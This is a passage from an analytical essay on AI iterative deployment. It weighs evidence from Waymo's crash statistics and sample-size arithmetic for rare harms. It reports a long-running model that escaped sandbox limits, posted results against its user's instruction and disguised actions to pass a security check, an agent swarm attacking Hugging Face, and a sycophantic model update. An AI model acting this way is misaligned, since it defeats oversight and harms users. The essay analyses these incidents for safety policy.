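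OpenAI did learn from releasing the faulty update. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the quantitative results are good, and planned an extra trial with volunteers in some cases. It also realised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Laboratory tests could hardly have shown that, but OpenAI could have learned it from the version people were already using, without releasing the update.

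The episode also complicates Trager's point about small changes, because a minor update markedly altered the model's behaviour. Since the update was small, OpenAI had a good previous version to restore, and it could do so within days because it ran the service itself. OpenAI did not say how many people the update harmed, and restoring the old version could not undo anything they had done on the updated model's advice.

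### The long-running model and who needs access

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published another account of learning from use, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. The company had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had already disproved a mathematical conjecture. OpenAI allowed its staff limited use of the model and monitored what it did.

Earlier models stopped when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an AI system away from other computers, but this model often kept trying. Once it got around the restrictions and posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on an internal channel. Another time it disguised its actions to get past a security check. OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behaviour.

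OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the result is not. The monitor can halt the work and alert the user. When staff replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misbehaviour they missed to be of low severity. A replay is a rough test, since the model may not misbehave the same way twice. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

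This is better evidence than the GPT-4o update that real use reveals what tests miss, but it also counts against the premise that lessons carry over. OpenAI's years of experience with earlier models had not prepared it for one that worked for longer and was more persistent. Developers had built many of their safety controls to check one action at a time, and those controls were not enough for the new model. Trager had warned of roughly this problem.

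OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is fair if iterative deployment includes a trial among a company's own staff, but the experience doesn't support releasing the model to the public. OpenAI says it could find the problems, pause, and fix them because the deployment was limited and monitored. With millions of users, the same model would have had far more opportunities to do things nobody had asked for, and OpenAI would have found it harder to monitor.

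A defender of public release could reply that OpenAI's staff are not typical users. Few of them would probably ask a research model for advice on a divorce, and presumably none would use it to run a fraud. New groups will find new faults, which is a good reason to widen access eventually, but only after the present group has stopped finding serious ones. OpenAI already allowed for this in the 2025 document, where it wrote that it might restrict riskier models to trusted users or constrained settings, or release technologies that an AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. Mowshowitz also thinks that a developer can responsibly move faster with closed deployment than with open, because it has better options if something goes wrong. He adds that iterative deployment is a good policy only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

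A trial inside the company is safer than a public release only if the company can contain the model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results its model had posted, but several people had already seen them and copied the method. That did no harm, but in the same month a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face.

### What delay would cost

If delay did no harm, a developer could continue its internal trials until they stopped revealing unexpected behavior. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic believe delay would do great harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also argues that if careful developers did not build the technology, authoritarian governments might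 get it instead.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls the need for protection against other AI systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly (*An Alien Mind*, 2026). AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and he thinks there is little time to secure critical systems with the best models available. He expects people will later need AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection.

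These claims are harder to check than RAND's, which start from a known number of road deaths. Amodei's estimate depends on future models discovering new cures. The potential benefit is much larger than that of automated vehicles, but also much less certain.

It is also unclear whether either benefit depends on public release. Medical researchers and security teams can use a model that the public can't, as OpenAI's vetted customers did with GPT-6 Cyber. Ordinary users do lose something by waiting, such as health information, which Pachocki says his loved ones have found helpful. But the largest claims are about the harm of developing AI later or keeping it from specialists, so they are weak reasons for giving it to everyone at once.

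Kahn calls Pachocki's argument circular because its answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. That is a little unfair, since defenders may need better systems if other people will build dangerous ones anyway. But the argument is weaker if everyone can agree to slow down, and it works only if the defensive systems are themselves trustworthy. Pachocki accepts both points and says that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

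### Large benefits and a slower pace

In September 2026 Pachocki and Amodei both called for slower development. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. OpenAI has monitored its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and its tests show that this method is becoming less reliable. A lesson can therefore hold for several models and then fail. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

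Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

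Someone can expect large benefits from AI and still want to wait for them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would bring equal benefits every year for 50 years. A year's delay would lose a fiftieth of them. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered, by more than about two percentage points, the chance of a disaster that destroyed all the benefits. This calculation ignores the people who would die during the year, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the trade-off in terms of life expectancy. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. This judgement would be hard to test.

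Like OpenAI, he bases his argument on learning, but he uses it to support going more slowly. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers already have plenty to study without building stronger ones. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If he is right, lessons about alignment from the models of 2023 were of limited use for those of 2026, which would weaken OpenAI's premise that developers learn from each model how to make the next one safe. Pachocki offers some evidence to the contrary, since training on human feedback, which was key to early assistants, came out of work on improving the models themselves.

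On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that developers should slow down. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial".

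After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using that model for research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the wait gives human researchers time to examine the new model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large advance, and to let the authorities block a model's release, or even its use inside the company, if the risk is unacceptable. Such a wait would leave time to learn from one model before building the next, which iterative deployment depends on.

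On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, although they still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). They said OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). Pachocki had argued on 22 November for shared measures of progress and monitoring to guide such decisions (People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

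Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, so its current customers lost little from the delay. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes developers can build AI safely. These are fair criticisms of how much the companies have shown, but they aren't arguments against slowing down.

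Companies can also slow releases without slowing training. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI developer, said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect the public from undiscovered faults. But it would also widen the gap between companies' internal models and their released ones, so an eventual release would bring the sudden jump that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

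## What each system is measured against

Waymo can estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had in its place, because police forces and highway agencies have counted human drivers' crashes and miles for decades. OpenAI can't make a comparable estimate for ChatGPT, partly because of secrecy but also because nobody has records of what its users would otherwise have done.

### How a driving baseline is built

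The comparison is between the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers, calculated as crashes divided by miles driven. Waymo publishes both rates on a web page, along with the data behind them. Each step in calculating the human rate involves a choice that can change the result.

A benchmark for human drivers can count either crashes or crashed vehicles. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, while Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. When a Waymo collides with a Ford, Waymo's record gains one crashed vehicle, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3. Using the 1.9 would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

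The human crash rate depends even more on location. Waymo takes its human figures from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The resulting human rate for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so a single national average would be wrong for both.

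A federal estimate suggests that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas companies running automated vehicles must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is based on a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that under-reporting may differ from city to city.

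The last choice is how severe a crash must be to count. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes in which police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. It doesn't correct the human rates for unreported crashes in the two more serious classes, because it has no good estimate of how many there are. If some do go unreported, the uncorrected rates make human drivers look safer than they are.

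By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) covered the figures in September, and they were still the latest on Waymo's page in late November. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the approximate number of crashes.

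| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent |

The 95 per cent reduction rests on three crashes. If there had been six, the reduction would have been about 90 per cent. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three, treating the human figure as exact, puts the reduction between 85 and 99 per cent. The count may be slightly low, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" in this class if it can't get the police report in time. But a great many crashes would have to be missing to bring the count near the human figure of 58.

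Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo has also called its taxis "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". On the June figures, the ratio is about 19 for serious crashes but between five and six for injury crashes, so such a claim means little unless it specifies the severity class.

The table has no separate line for deaths. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimates that it would take about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that such crashes happen no more than once every 100 million miles on average. RAND's model measures safety in lives, but the best evidence for early release does not yet show an effect on deaths. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since speeding and inattention cause both, but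 that is still an inference.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). To account for unreported crashes, it left the human count unchanged and included only those automated vehicle crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

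The federal database held 1,692 reports for July 2021 to December 2024, but many were duplicates, leaving 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of the remaining 736 and judged that 159 were, or might have been, worth reporting. In 64 of those, a Waymo car was driving itself with nobody at the wheel.

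These judgements are subjective, which Teoh and colleagues call perhaps the main limitation of their study. They checked the judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, and found such signs in 68 per cent of the crashes they had called reportable and 16 per cent of the rest. They also counted every "maybe" against the cars.

Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities and years. That is 68 per cent fewer, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, but with only 14 such crashes the interval is wider, from 68 to 89 per cent. Waymo's own method is different but gives about the same reduction, which is some evidence that both methods are sound.

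Austin was the exception. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate there 4 per cent above that of human drivers (the paper has 3 per cent). Waymo had driven barely half a million miles in Austin and had two crashes, compared with an expected 1.9 for human drivers. With one crash instead of two, its rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate, so the Austin figure is almost no evidence of whether the cars were worse there. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city, and it reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

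The two sources differ much more on the human crash rate than on Waymo's. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo corrects for unreported crashes and weights its benchmark towards the busy streets where its taxis go. The IIHS team did neither, and its San Francisco figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas where Waymo wasn't driving. The sources also cover different years. Within each source, the human and Waymo rates are roughly comparable, and both sources find a large reduction in injury crashes in the city, about 90 per cent for Waymo and 76 per cent for IIHS. Comparing Waymo's figure for its own crash rate with the IIHS human rate would give a reduction of only 47 per cent.

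The IIHS study's judgements are independent, but its data are less so, because the crash reports and the mileage both came from Waymo. In January 2026, before the study appeared, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know". The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees and points out that anyone can download the data. Timothy B. Lee's team at the newsletter Understanding AI regularly goes through the crash reports and has occasionally found errors in how Waymo classified them. Lee told The Argument that he could think of nothing obvious about these crashes that Waymo should release but doesn't. Zipper's answer now looks too cautious for Waymo's cars on city streets in the places where they have driven most.

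### Which driver, which car and which streets

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues say it is legitimate to compare automated vehicles either with how people actually drive or with how well a person could drive, and that crashing less often than people do doesn't by itself make a vehicle "safe". In some of its other research, Waymo uses a tougher standard, a simulated driver who is sober and always has their eyes on the danger. Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for this standard because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

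The average driver is the right comparison for judging what happens when robotaxis replace some of today's traffic, but it may not be for an individual passenger. Someone who would otherwise have taken an Uber wants to know how the robotaxi compares with Uber drivers, who are presumably drunk less often than the general public. Cruise used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as its baseline, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that they had one crash every 15,414 miles. That is about 65 per million miles, 16 times the rate of about 4 that IIHS found for human drivers. The ride-hail drivers can't have been 16 times worse, so the researchers, who studied the vehicles directly, probably counted small bumps that never reach a police database. A company will look much better compared with a rate of 65 than with a rate of 4, unless it counts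 its own bumps just as carefully.

Using professional drivers as the benchmark can also reverse the result. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's whole record includes only three such crashes, so the claim would be very sensitive to the dates it covered and to what it counted as serious. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hail fleets allow a comparison across a wide range of outcomes.

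The choice of comparison cars matters less. Waymo's taxis are newer than most vehicles on the road, and newer vehicles have better brakes and warning systems. But a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that the taxis had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models.

A robotaxi can also crash with nobody inside it. That was true of 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, and these crashes were less likely to injure anyone. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but part of it comes from the cars being empty rather than from better driving. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. This is good evidence about how well the cars drive, but it doesn't account for the extra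 miles they drive empty. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, and replaces a private car that would have made only the passenger's trip, then 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile driven becomes 64 per cent fewer per mile travelled with a passenger.

Waymo has an advantage because it chooses where it drives. Matching the human benchmark to the same streets removes much of this advantage, but some differences remain. The mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, even though people crash more late at night. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow. The published comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them, so the 82 per cent figure was not evidence against California's freeway ban.

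For now, the evidence that automated vehicles are safer than people applies only to Waymo's. Companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data for a comparison. In 2023, Cruise had 38 driverless crashes that IIHS judged reportable or possibly reportable, and Waymo had 16. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody outside the company can tell how much of that difference came from worse driving and how much from driving more miles. IIHS wants the regulator to require mileage reports from every company, and Axios reports that Waymo supports better reporting requirements.

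### What an average leaves out

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on vehicle safety for decades, objects to relying on an aggregate figure at all. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), he and Michael Wagner argued that a credible target must count injuries as well as deaths, reflect local conditions instead of a national fatality rate, and consider who bears the risk. Waymo's page now meets many of these requirements. Koopman and William Widen went further in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), arguing that acceptable safety requires more than a lower net risk than a human driver's. It also depends, in their view, on considerations such as negligence, fairness, and the transfer of risk from one group to another.

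A driver who runs a red light and hits somebody can't defend herself against a negligence claim by pointing to twenty years of careful driving. A low overall crash rate seems an equally poor defence for a robotaxi company that knows its software sometimes ignores red lights and keeps using it. An excellent average can include one indefensible behaviour that may be easy to fix.

Crash data can partly measure the risk to particular groups. Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65, and a 93 per cent reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. The earlier IIHS study, which covered far fewer miles, put Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, but that was based on three crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. On present evidence, Waymo isn't making its passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk.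 Crash counts are less able to measure the risk to road workers, because they leave out cars that enter a construction zone without hitting anything.

The objection therefore doesn't undermine Waymo's figures, but it does limit what a regulator can do with them. The figures also come only after a release. Waymo describes them as a check at that stage and says it uses other methods beforehand to decide whether a new version is safe enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, point out that there is no systematic programme for outsiders to test automated vehicles. They propose one that would combine something like a driving test with simulated traffic. Dangerous situations would come up unusually often in the simulation, and a statistical correction would keep the estimated crash rate unbiased.

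### Looking for the equivalent of a mile

To publish a table like Waymo's for ChatGPT, OpenAI would need a task that people also do, a unit of use to divide by, and some idea of who or what the chatbot had replaced.

A taxi ride is the same task whether a person or a computer drives, and people agree on what a good ride is. ChatGPT is used for tasks as different as drafting a tenant's letter and giving marriage advice, so no single baseline fits them all. Even for one kind of request, the baseline depends on what the user would otherwise have done, which the developer doesn't know. Someone who asks about chest pain at two in the morning might otherwise have phoned a nurse, searched the web or gone back to sleep. The same answer could be worse than the nurse's but much better than going back to sleep. Some uses don't replace anyone's work, as when a shopkeeper who might never have hired a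 programmer gets a chatbot to write a stock-keeping program.

Messages and users are the obvious units of exposure for general-purpose AI, but both vary more than miles do. Waymo's weighting by district shows how much miles differ, but one message may ask for a pancake recipe while another sets an agent to work for a whole day. The rate of harm per message could also fall without any harm being prevented. If a chatbot asked enough questions before answering to double the number of messages, it could halve its harms per message.

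The harms of general-purpose AI are no easier to count. A car crash leaves physical damage and, if it is bad enough, a police report. Researchers can also estimate how many crashes go unreported by comparing police counts with insurance data and a national phone survey. Bad advice from a chatbot has no equivalent of the police count. When the faulty update to GPT-4o urged people towards impulsive decisions, they had no obvious place to report the results, and many may never have connected those results to the chatbot's advice.

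Benefits are also hard to count, even in programming, where computers log almost everything. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). An AI developer could therefore report a gain six times as large by using activity instead of releases, and might have very little to report if it used downloads. Downloads are an imperfect measure, since a company may write software only for itself. But the measured benefit seems to shrink as the measure moves from what the model produces towards what people wanted it for.

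The benefits and harms of automated driving can both be counted in crashes, so the crashes it prevents offset the crashes it causes. General-purpose AI has no such common unit, and someone has to decide, for example, how many finished programs make up for one emptied bank account. People will disagree about this, and more data on the benefits and harms will not resolve the disagreement.

### Marginal risk as a substitute

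Developers and regulators mostly assess marginal risk, usually for one kind of misuse at a time, rather than attempt that sum. As in a drug trial, they compare two similar groups. One attempts a task with the model, and the other attempts it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The difference in their results is the model's contribution.

Measuring marginal risk is a sensible way to find out whether a model is dangerous in a particular way, but it covers only the harm. Waymo's 82 per cent is a net figure, because it already includes the crashes that its cars had and human drivers would have avoided. A low marginal risk of bioterrorism removes one objection to releasing a model but doesn't show a net benefit, since the model might still be useless. A model that does add some risk might also be worth having for other reasons.

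The baseline also moves. Human driving changes slowly, but what people can already do with AI changes whenever somebody releases a model. If each new model made a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed at something dangerous than the last one did, each developer could truthfully say that it had added little. After ten releases, though, the novice would be about six times as likely to succeed. To notice this, a developer would have to compare each new model with a fixed starting point, such as the internet without AI, as well as with what is already available.

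Biology has one of the few direct tests. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned the novices to work with help from AI models or with only the internet, so differences in skill or motivation should roughly even out. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

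This result leaves open whether the models helped. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. On a standard calculation, results like these are compatible with AI having cut the novices' chances by more than three-quarters or having nearly tripled them. The individual tasks give a little more information. The AI group did better on four of the five, including growing cells, which 69 per cent managed against 55 per cent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most natural reading is that AI helped modestly, though it may not have helped at all.

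The trial has the same weakness as the IIHS result for Austin, where two crashes decided the outcome. But Waymo could settle the question in Austin by driving another 20 million miles with much the same system. Hong and colleagues would need hundreds more volunteers and months of laboratory time, and by then the models would be out of date. The models they tested date from the middle of 2025 and are already several generations old. The trial also tested novices, so it can't show what the same models would do for a trained biologist, who might get more out of them or hardly need them. The trial is good evidence that the AI of 2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists over one summer, but it is a weak baseline for a release decision in late 2026.

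### A use with a proper baseline

The difficulty comes from the models' generality, so it should shrink when someone uses one for a single purpose. Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model. It runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record and warns them of likely mistakes. The clinician can ignore the warnings.

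*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had a tool called AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, over 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The paper estimated that giving the tool to all of Penda's clinicians would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

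Unlike ChatGPT as a whole, AI Consult has a defined task (a consultation), a unit of exposure (a visit) and an alternative to compare it with (a clinician at the same company without the tool). The reviewers examined what the clinician finally did, so errors that the tool caused count against it, just as a Waymo's crashes do. The 16 per cent result is a little above RAND's most permissive threshold for automated cars. But AI Consult is more like driver assistance, because a person makes every decision. The study measured the clinician and the tool together, so it doesn't show how the model would do alone.

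One reason for caution is that OpenAI took part in the study and has an interest in the result. Penda also had to work at getting its clinicians to heed the warnings, so another chain of clinics that merely installed the software might see less benefit. Most importantly, fewer errors in patient records may not mean healthier patients. Many mistakes in primary care do no lasting damage because the patient would have recovered anyway, and the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they were doing afterwards. Penda and PATH, a global health non-profit, set up a randomised trial to measure patients' outcomes directly.

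A good result from that trial would support using AI Consult at Penda, and perhaps in similar clinics elsewhere. It would give much weaker support for releasing the underlying model to the public, because most people who asked it about their symptoms would have no clinician to overrule a bad answer, and no reviewer would see what they did next.

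## How much evidence can rule out rare, serious harm

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 are enough to show that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but not that they kill people less often, because deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to provide such evidence. The same arithmetic applies to anything that fails rarely, including an AI model.

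### The sample-size rule

Suppose a car has a probability R of a fatal crash in any given mile. Its chance of getting through one mile safely is 1 − R, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − R) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − R)ⁿ. That chance shrinks as n grows. Once it has fallen to 5 per cent, a fleet with that crash rate would have a clean record only one time in 20, so anyone who sees a clean record can reject R, and every higher rate, with 95 per cent confidence. For any level of confidence C, the required distance is the n at which (1 − R)ⁿ equals 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

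n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − R)

When R is small, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3 divided by R at 95 per cent confidence. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes n about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95 per cent is how often the test would catch a fleet that was not safer than people. It is not the chance that a fleet with a clean record is safer, so someone who had strong reasons to distrust the cars beforehand could reasonably still distrust them afterwards.

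It is also the easiest version of the problem, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a death rate like the human one to within 20 per cent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that they were safer at all. If they were 5 per cent safer, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

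RAND's most permissive release policy would allow cars on sale once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock don't say how many miles it would take to show this from deaths alone, but their formula gives about 51 billion. Waymo would need roughly 250 years to drive that far at its present pace. A regulator who adopted the policy could therefore never confirm from deaths alone that a car had qualified before it went on sale.

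### Why Waymo's mileage does not settle its death rate

In 2016, when Google's fleet of 55 cars (later Waymo's) had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by driving them before release. They were right that the driving couldn't be done before release, since Waymo got its mileage by operating without drivers. Waymo must have passed 275 million miles early in July 2026, but proving safety would also have required a clean record over that distance, which Waymo doesn't have.

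Humanoid Liability, a website that lists Waymo incidents, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a 27-year-old man died. A Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light. The site is not a strong source and may not list every death. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's latest figures. A car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

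A fair comparison must include deaths that no driver could have done much about, because the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles also includes blameless drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that a striking number involved serious mistakes by other drivers. With one death, the distance needed to exclude the human rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and with two to about 580 million. With one death in 271.3 million miles, we can exclude at 95 per cent confidence only rates above about 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is 60 per cent higher than the human rate.

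The national death rate is also the wrong benchmark for Waymo. It counts a death in a three-car crash once, but that death would appear in the record of each car, which makes Waymo look worse than it should. The national rate also includes fast rural roads and motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and this makes Waymo look better than it should. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). If people driving on those roads killed half as many per mile as the national rate, the fleet would need to drive twice as far for the same comparison.

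The car also changed over the course of those miles. Waymo now has a sixth generation of its driving system and in July began trying it in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. If a new version had driven only 50 million of the miles, all without a death, its own record would rule out only death rates above about 6 per 100 million miles. The older miles are still some evidence about the new version, because engineers keep most of what worked, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

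None of this makes it likely that Waymo's cars kill more people than human drivers do, given how rarely they cause serious injuries.

### The same rule for AI

For a catastrophe caused by AI, the natural unit is a system-year, meaning one AI system in use for one year. To exclude a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000, the formula requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 system-years without a catastrophe. Ten companies that had each run a frontier model for four years without a catastrophe would have only 40 system-years between them, enough to exclude a yearly risk above about 7 per cent. Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 is lenient, because ten systems that each carried that risk would cause about one catastrophe a century on average.

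A popular model runs as thousands of copies and holds millions of conversations, so a single year of use can reasonably count as far more than one trial for small, separate mistakes. But a thousand copies behaving well for a year is closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand when the concern is a catastrophe that would arise from something all the copies share, such as a hidden tendency in the weights or a weakness that attackers could use everywhere at once.

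Frequent minor failures can be measured much sooner. If a fault affects one user in a million each week, a service with a billion weekly users will have about 1,000 cases in the first week. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, the standard that requires 8.8 billion miles for road deaths, takes 96 cases, which this service would have in about 16 hours.

| What a clean record is meant to exclude, at 95 per cent confidence | Exposure needed without a failure |
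|---|---|
| More than 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| More than 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| More than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| A chatbot fault in more than 1 in a million conversations | 3 million conversations |
| An AI catastrophe in more than 1 in 1,000 system-years | 3,000 system-years |

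OpenAI can therefore learn about a common fault in ChatGPT faster than Waymo can learn about almost any fault in its vehicles, which supports iterative deployment for common faults. But years of smooth operation for hundreds of millions of people are very weak evidence about a serious harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, so developers should not use that record to rule one out.

### What the rule assumes

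The formula treats every trial as independent, which is roughly true of ordinary crashes. A taxi that hits a cyclist in Phoenix doesn't make one in Atlanta more likely to do so. Independence is less true of faults in shared software, as when three Waymos had the same kind of trouble at a freeway construction zone in one day. With AI models, users also copy each other. Once somebody posts a jailbreak (a way of wording a request that gets past a model's refusals) online, thousands of people may use it the same evening.

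The trials must also resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. A car company can arrange this fairly well because it chooses where to drive. Before opening to the public in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, Waymo planned to carry employees there without a driver, and in Dallas it planned to test freeways before taking passengers on them. The developer of a general-purpose model has much less control over where customers use it. They connect it to their email, their company's database or a laboratory robot, and each connection can give the model an ability that the developer never tested.

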